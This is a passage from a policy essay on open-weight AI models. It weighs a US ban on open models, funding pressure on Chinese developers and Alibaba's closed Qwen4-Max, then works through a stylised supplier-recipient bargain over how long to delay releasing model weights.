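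Lambert thinks a US-only ban would fail, because a criminal could easily get the same model from elsewhere. Allied governments could get it too, so a ban would not lengthen the lag for those willing to use Chinese models. But a ban could hurt governments that refuse Chinese models, since they rely on American open models such as Amazon's Ergo. If American companies could no longer publish stronger models, these governments' only new substitutes would come from Europe.

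Funding problems could have a wider effect than law. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, predicted that Chinese open developers would have trouble raising money as early as late 2026 and that their models would be weaker three to nine months later. The sharp rise in Z.ai's market value suggests that investors disagreed, at least over the summer.

Success might also lead companies to stop publishing weights. *Open Weight Durability*, a blog post, argues that companies publish weights largely because they are behind, and that a Chinese company whose models beat Claude or GPT would probably keep them closed. In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights and claimed that it rivalled the best American models, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. This only loosely fits the prediction, because Alibaba had also kept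 its earlier Max models closed when they were further behind.

A longer lag makes old weights more useful to the recipient, but it also increases the supplier's loss from releasing them. In the invented bargain, suppose the supplier agreed to a six-month rule when the lag was 8 months. If the lag grew to 24 months, the supplier would lose nine times as much as it expected, while the recipient's gain would only triple.

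That calculation assumes that one lag determines both sides' results. If open releases became rare because Chinese companies had caught up and closed their models, there would be two lags. The supplier's strategic loss would depend mainly on how soon China had an equal model, open or closed, and the recipient's gain would depend on how soon a free one appeared. Suppose China trails by seven months, its average since 2023, while the wait for a free model grows to 24 months. If the supplier released its weights at seven months, it would lose nothing in its competition with China, and the recipient would gain 42.5 of a possible 60 units.

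On those assumptions, fewer open releases would make the bargain more attractive to both governments, and it could remain worthwhile at far more expected harm than the 9 units that would make the original version fail. But the expected harm would also be larger, because criminals would have no free model of equal skill. A leak would give them all of the old model's dangerous abilities, whereas today it might add only a little to what they can download.
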